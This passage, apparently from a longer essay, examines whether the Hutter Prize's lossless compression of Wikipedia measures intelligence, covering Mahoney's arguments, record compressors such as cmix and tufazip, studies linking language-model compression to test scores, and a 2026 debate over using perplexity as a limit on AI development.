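The conclusion is about programs that have reached human level, so a 1% smaller file doesn't necessarily show 1% more understanding, or any more at all. A bit saved by matching "HTML" counts the same as a bit saved by knowing about SGML. Entrants can also gain by modelling spelling and markup better. The organisers reply that compressing the natural language in the file is a hard AI problem, whatever else the file contains. That is a reason to expect the best possible compressor to be intelligent, but it doesn't show where any particular gain came from. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* shows that, even in theory, a shorter combined description of model and data doesn't always mean a better model.

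There is some evidence that better compressors use more of the structure of language. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) ran seven compressors on Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, then swapped pairs of letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases to disrupt spelling, syntax and meaning. Judging by how much their output grew after the swaps, the better compressors made greater use of syntax and meaning.

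This supports a modest version of the premise, but a program can compress text less well when phrases are swapped merely because it has learned which words usually appear next to each other. Ten years later, Mahoney wrote that the common compression methods still did not model text above the level of words.

### Lossless and lossy compression

People usually remember the gist of a text and forget the exact words. A contest that requires programs to reproduce every byte might therefore reward the wrong ability. The organisers reply that anyone can make a lossy compressor lossless by adding a list of corrections. Whether this answers the objection depends on how much space the corrections take.

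Mahoney estimates that if there were 1,000 ways to word a sentence's idea, recording the writer's choice would take log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. At decomp8's average of 1.28 bits per character, a sentence of 100 characters takes 128 bits, so the choice of wording would account for about 8%. That share is small, but it is eight times the 1% improvement needed for an award. With a million possible wordings, the share would be 16%.

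The organisers also argue that noise adds the same number of bytes to every entrant's archive. This is true of completely random detail, which cannot change the ranking, though it does make percentage gains look smaller. If a quarter of an archive were noise, a 1% saving overall would be a 1.33% saving on the rest. But the organisers also argue that apparent noise can contain useful patterns, such as typing errors that swap y and z because of a country's keyboard layout. If so, an entrant could save bytes by modelling keyboards, and the errors would not add the same amount to every archive.

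They also reply that lossless compression implies AI and lossy compression does not. The first claim can only be true of compression at or near human level, since zip is lossless too. They add that the contest is not meant to imitate the brain. Mahoney explains that people can know a language well and still be unable to compress it losslessly, because no two people would agree on the precise probabilities.

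The best reason for requiring an exact copy is that a computer can check one in moments, while a contest that allowed lossy compression would need human judges to decide whether the restored text kept the original's meaning.

### Mahoney's argument from the Turing test

In the same 1999 paper, Mahoney also argues, without relying on AIXI, that ideal text compression is at least as hard as passing the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

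Let L be the probability distribution of the person's answers, M the machine's, and J the distribution that the judge expects. The cross-entropy H_J(M) = −Σ M(x) log J(x) is the average surprise, in bits, that the machine's answers cause the judge. Mahoney assumes that the judge takes the less surprising party for the human, so the machine wins when

H_J(M) < H_J(L).

Suppose people answer a question with "red" 70% of the time and "pink" 30% of the time, and the judge knows this. A person's answers cause 0.88 bits of surprise on average. A machine that answers "red" 99% of the time causes only 0.53 bits, so it wins without matching human behaviour. But if the machine's model is used to compress human answers, it needs 2.00 bits per answer, compared with a minimum of 0.88, because each "pink" takes so many bits to encode. Only a model with M = L reaches the minimum, which is why Mahoney considers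 ideal compression the harder problem.

In a later version of the argument, Mahoney points out that an ideal model of human dialogue could also take the test directly. For each possible answer, it would divide the probability of the question followed by that answer by the probability of the question alone, then choose an answer from the resulting distribution. This requires a model of conversation, but the prize uses encyclopedia articles.

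Programs were far from the ideal in 1999. After Mahoney reduced the text of *Alice in Wonderland* to letters and spaces, the best of the seven compressors needed 1.86 bits per character. Experiments in which people predicted English text had put the limit at 1.3 or lower.

The argument does not show that the better of two imperfect compressors is more intelligent. A machine that answers "red" and "pink" equally often would compress the human answers to 1 bit each, half the size that the machine favouring "red" achieves. But its own answers would surprise the judge by 1.13 bits on average, more than the 0.88 bits for a person's answers, so it would fail the test even though the worse compressor passes.

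## What later records and language models show

In July 2007, just after paq8hp12 had compressed enwik8 to 1.319 bits per character, Bowery wrote that the next winner would probably reach the threshold of human performance, which Claude Shannon had put between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. He added that the prize looked on track to deliver practical AI.

The next winner, decomp8, reached about 1.28 bits per character in 2009, so the forecast was right about the number. But decomp8 had nothing like a person's command of language, and it could only restore one file. Reaching 1.3 also required only a 1.4% improvement on paq8hp12, little more than the 1% minimum for any winner. The lower end of Shannon's range, 0.6 bits per character, was much further off. At that rate, enwik8 would take up 7.5 million bytes, less than half of decomp8's total.

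Shannon's range also applies to a different kind of text. The people in those experiments guessed ordinary prose in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. Enwik8 has capitals, digits and punctuation, which make it harder to predict, but about a quarter of it is markup, much of which is easier to predict. If decomp8 used half a bit per byte on the 25 million bytes of markup, it used 1.53 bits per byte on the other 75 million, well above Shannon's range. The text alone would average 1.3 bits per byte or less only if the markup took at least 1.2 bits per byte.

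The number of bits per character also depends on the length of the file. In Mahoney's results, paq8hp12any takes 1.30 bits per character on enwik8 and 1.06 on enwik9, at the same memory setting. The program is equally intelligent in both runs, but it has more text to learn from in the longer file. A human threshold in bits per character therefore means little unless the text is specified too.

### The records after decomp8

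Rhatushnyak won a fourth award in November 2017 with phda9, which reduced enwik8 to 15,284,944 bytes, or about 1.22 bits per character. When the contest moved to enwik9 in early 2020, a version of phda9 supplied the baseline. Nobody beat it for nearly a year, so from January 2021 Hutter eased the target by 5,000 bytes a day. The first winner turned out not to need the help. The Hutter Prize lists these totals for enwik9, in bytes:

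| Program | Author | Date | Total | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phda9 1.8 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | July 2019 | 116,673,681 | baseline |
| starlit | Artemiy Margaritov | May 2021 | 115,352,938 | 1.1% |
| fast cmix | Saurabh Kumar | July 2023 | 114,156,155 | 1.04% |
| fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | February 2024 | 112,578,322 | 1.38% |
| fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | September 2024 | 110,793,128 | 1.59% |

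As of April 2026, the prize had no later winner. All four winning programs build on cmix, Knoll's open-source compressor, which reused code from paq8hp12 and added a neural network to the many small models. Progress has slowed. The four programs together cut the baseline size by 5.0% in about five years, whereas Rhatushnyak's first three winning entries cut the original baseline by 13% in less than three.

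Some recent gains came from the kind of change Rhatushnyak had suggested, such as grouping similar articles. According to *Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's fx2-cmix Wins 7950€ Hutter Prize Award!* (Bowery, 2024), fx2-cmix represents each article as a long list of numbers, reduces each list to a single number, and sorts the articles so that similar ones are next to each other. It also uses word types when it reduces words to their stems. Other changes only save time, which matters because fx2-cmix used 99% of the time the rules allow. For instance, the mixer doesn't update its weights when the error is small.

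These additions give the program more knowledge of how words and encyclopedia articles relate, which fits the prize's premise. But people worked out much of that knowledge and wrote it into the program, as Rhatushnyak had done with the dictionary.

### Neural compressors outside the prize's limits

The prize restricts entrants to roughly one processor core, 10 gigabytes of memory and 50 hours of running time. Mahoney's benchmark uses the same file and also counts the program's size, but it allows much more hardware. In March 2026, Fabrice Bellard's nncp led the benchmark with a total of 107,261,318 bytes. Nncp is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Cmix was second with 108,244,767 bytes, and fx2-cmix was third. Paq8hp12any, almost nineteen years old, was still fifteenth.

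Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) describes a newer Transformer compressor that reduces enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes, including the program. That is 1.7% less than nncp and 4.9% less than the prize record. Tufazip ranked second on the benchmark when He submitted it on 7 September 2026. Downing's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (2026) reports that by late November a dozen hybrid compressors had better scores, though none relied on a neural network alone.

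Tufazip's network has 163 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that the program learns. At one byte each, they would take up more space than the whole archive. To avoid storing them, the decoder relearns them from the text it has already restored, a method called sequential learning. It starts with a smaller network of 34 million parameters, which was trained beforehand and compressed to 4.33 megabytes, about one bit per parameter. The decoder copies this network's two layers to make twelve, which then develop separately as it processes the file. The smaller network makes up 4% of the total size, so it has to save more than 4.33 megabytes elsewhere to be worth including.

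Tufazip takes about a week to compress the file and another week to restore it, using two Nvidia B200 processors, which are among the chips used for large AI models.

### Whether one gigabyte is enough

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that the rule on program size now excludes the models responsible for most progress in AI, and that the prize's measure makes a model like GPT-5 "stupider than a cat". If one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits (0.00125 bytes) on every byte of text, it needs about 800 terabytes of text to offset its extra size. Enwik9 is 800,000 times smaller than that.

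The saving of 0.01 bits is an assumption, but measurements on real models point the same way. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, used three models of the open Qwen3 series to compress a megabyte of news articles from 2026, published about a year after the models' release. The figures are in bits per byte of text:

| Compressor | Model size at one byte per parameter | News articles, without the model |
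|---|---|---|
| gzip | negligible | 3.03 |
| zstd | negligible | 2.47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 GB | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 GB | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 GB | 0.60 |

Greene estimates that, with its weights counted, the smallest model overtakes zstd, a widely used compressor, only after about 2.88 gigabytes of such text. By the same arithmetic, the 14-gigabyte model would need roughly 530 gigabytes to overtake the smallest one. Neither could win the Hutter Prize with its weights included, even if it predicted enwik9 perfectly, because the smallest model alone is several times larger than the record total of 111 megabytes.

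In the Hutter Prize's FAQ, the organisers say they suspect that large networks may only appear better than the record programs because their training data can contain the test text. Greene's results weaken this explanation, since the models could not have memorised news from the following year, yet they compressed it to a third of the size of zstd's output or less.

The organisers' other reply is sequential learning. An untrained network has a short description (its structure, learning rule and starting weights), so the entry's size includes the extra bits from poor early predictions but not the finished weights. If a network has to retrain from scratch as the text grows, the organisers suggest doing so only each time the amount of text doubles. Training on 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on up to n means processing about 2n units in total, compared with about n²/2 for retraining after every unit.

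This answers the objection about size, and it works in nncp and tufazip, but it doesn't answer the objection about scale. The organisers concede that huge Transformers are too slow for enwik9 under the contest's limits. A sequential learner also has only one gigabyte of text to learn from, while current language models learn from many thousands of times as much. To use that extra text, an entrant would have to include either the text or the weights trained on it in the entry, and both are far too large.

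Whether the limits are a mistake depends on the purpose of the contest. Bowery defends the single-processor limit on the grounds that it rewards better algorithms, whatever hardware the industry favours. But *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, and that its most durable contribution may be the two test files, which other researchers use for comparison.

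The essay proposes a contest on text that does not exist yet. Entrants would train on a public copy of Wikipedia and submit a frozen program, which the organisers would run on later edits with a fixed amount of computing. Entrants could not copy the answers into their programs, so the organisers would not need to count program size. Each entrant would also see the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them, so an exact copy of the champion would gain nothing. If the champion gave the next word a probability of 0.5 and the entrant gave it 0.6, the entrant would gain log2(0.6/0.5), or 0.26 bits.

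A contest on future Wikipedia edits would allow large models, but it would be less simple than the present one. Anyone can check an enwik9 entry at any time by running it and comparing two files. The new contest would need organisers with expensive hardware and rules about which edits count, and entrants could cheat by making the predicted edits themselves.

### Compression and test scores

Language models can provide direct evidence on the premise because they can both compress text and take tests. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues combined arithmetic coding with the predictions of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. This method reduced enwik9 to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. With the model's weights included, the total was about 140 times the size of the original file. Although Chinchilla had learned mainly from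 text, its ability to predict evidently went beyond the patterns of English, since it also compressed small image patches to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for the PNG format.

A year later, in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues measured how many bits per character 31 public language models needed to compress web text, computer code and mathematical papers. They compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was about −0.95 in each of the three areas, so a straight line accounted for around 90% of the variation in scores. Tommy He cites this result as a reason to study compression, but cautions that compression of one file is a limited measure of intelligence.

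For code, the relationship between compression and ability may not be linear. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested models on a wider range of programming languages and tasks, and measured compression on code the models had not seen. They found a logarithmic relationship and suggested that the earlier straight line was one end of the curve. Better compression still goes with greater ability, but the test-score gain for a given saving in bits depends on how good the model already is.

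These correlations support the premise for language models, but they are little help in interpreting a 3% gain by paq8hp, partly because the differences between the models are much larger. Greene's largest Qwen3 model needed 25% fewer bits than the smallest, whereas paq8hp12 won its award for an improvement of 3.5%, part of which came from shortening the program. A correlation across widely different models can be very strong even if small differences between similar models are mostly noise.

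The models in these studies also improve in much the same way, through larger networks and more training data. Together these improve text prediction and raise test scores, so they can produce the correlation even if no one deliberately improves compression. Rhatushnyak's gains had other causes, including a dictionary tuned to one file, and the correlation doesn't imply that reordering this dictionary would raise a test score.

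One could test the premise on paq8hp12. The program could answer multiple-choice questions by compressing each question with each possible answer and choosing the answer that adds the fewest bits. If paq8hp12 did better than paq8hp5 on many such questions, that would support the premise for compression gains of the size the prize rewards. Studies of compression and test scores have tested language models instead.

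### Perplexity as a yardstick in 2026

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, brought the same idea into a debate about limiting AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly training a compressor on a very large body of data and then harnessing the result. Pachocki proposed that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure, agree on limits based on it and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

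On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not specify the first limit or who would enforce it.

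Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed part of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity is proportional to the average number of bits needed to encode a token. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

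The slow period fits the proposal poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the progress between them came from work done after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The faster fall since then supports Pachocki better because it coincided with major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. But the test text was small, and Mowshowitz reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

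Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the company's own curve and called pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but Kaplan finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

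The main one is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with an index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
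| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 supports the premise. Its loss was 3% lower, about the size of an improvement that won Rhatushnyak an award, and its index was 10 points higher. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and it outscored GPT-4.5 despite compressing worse. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, while their index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Hutter's theory allows for such results, since it treats prediction as only one component of intelligence.

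Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can change the number by choosing different training data or a different test format. Differences in tokenization also distort comparisons between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token without improving prediction. Measuring bits per character on a common text would remove this distortion, but each company has used its own private code. According to oaoage, only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

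The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. Kaplan instead proposes a combination of measures covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.
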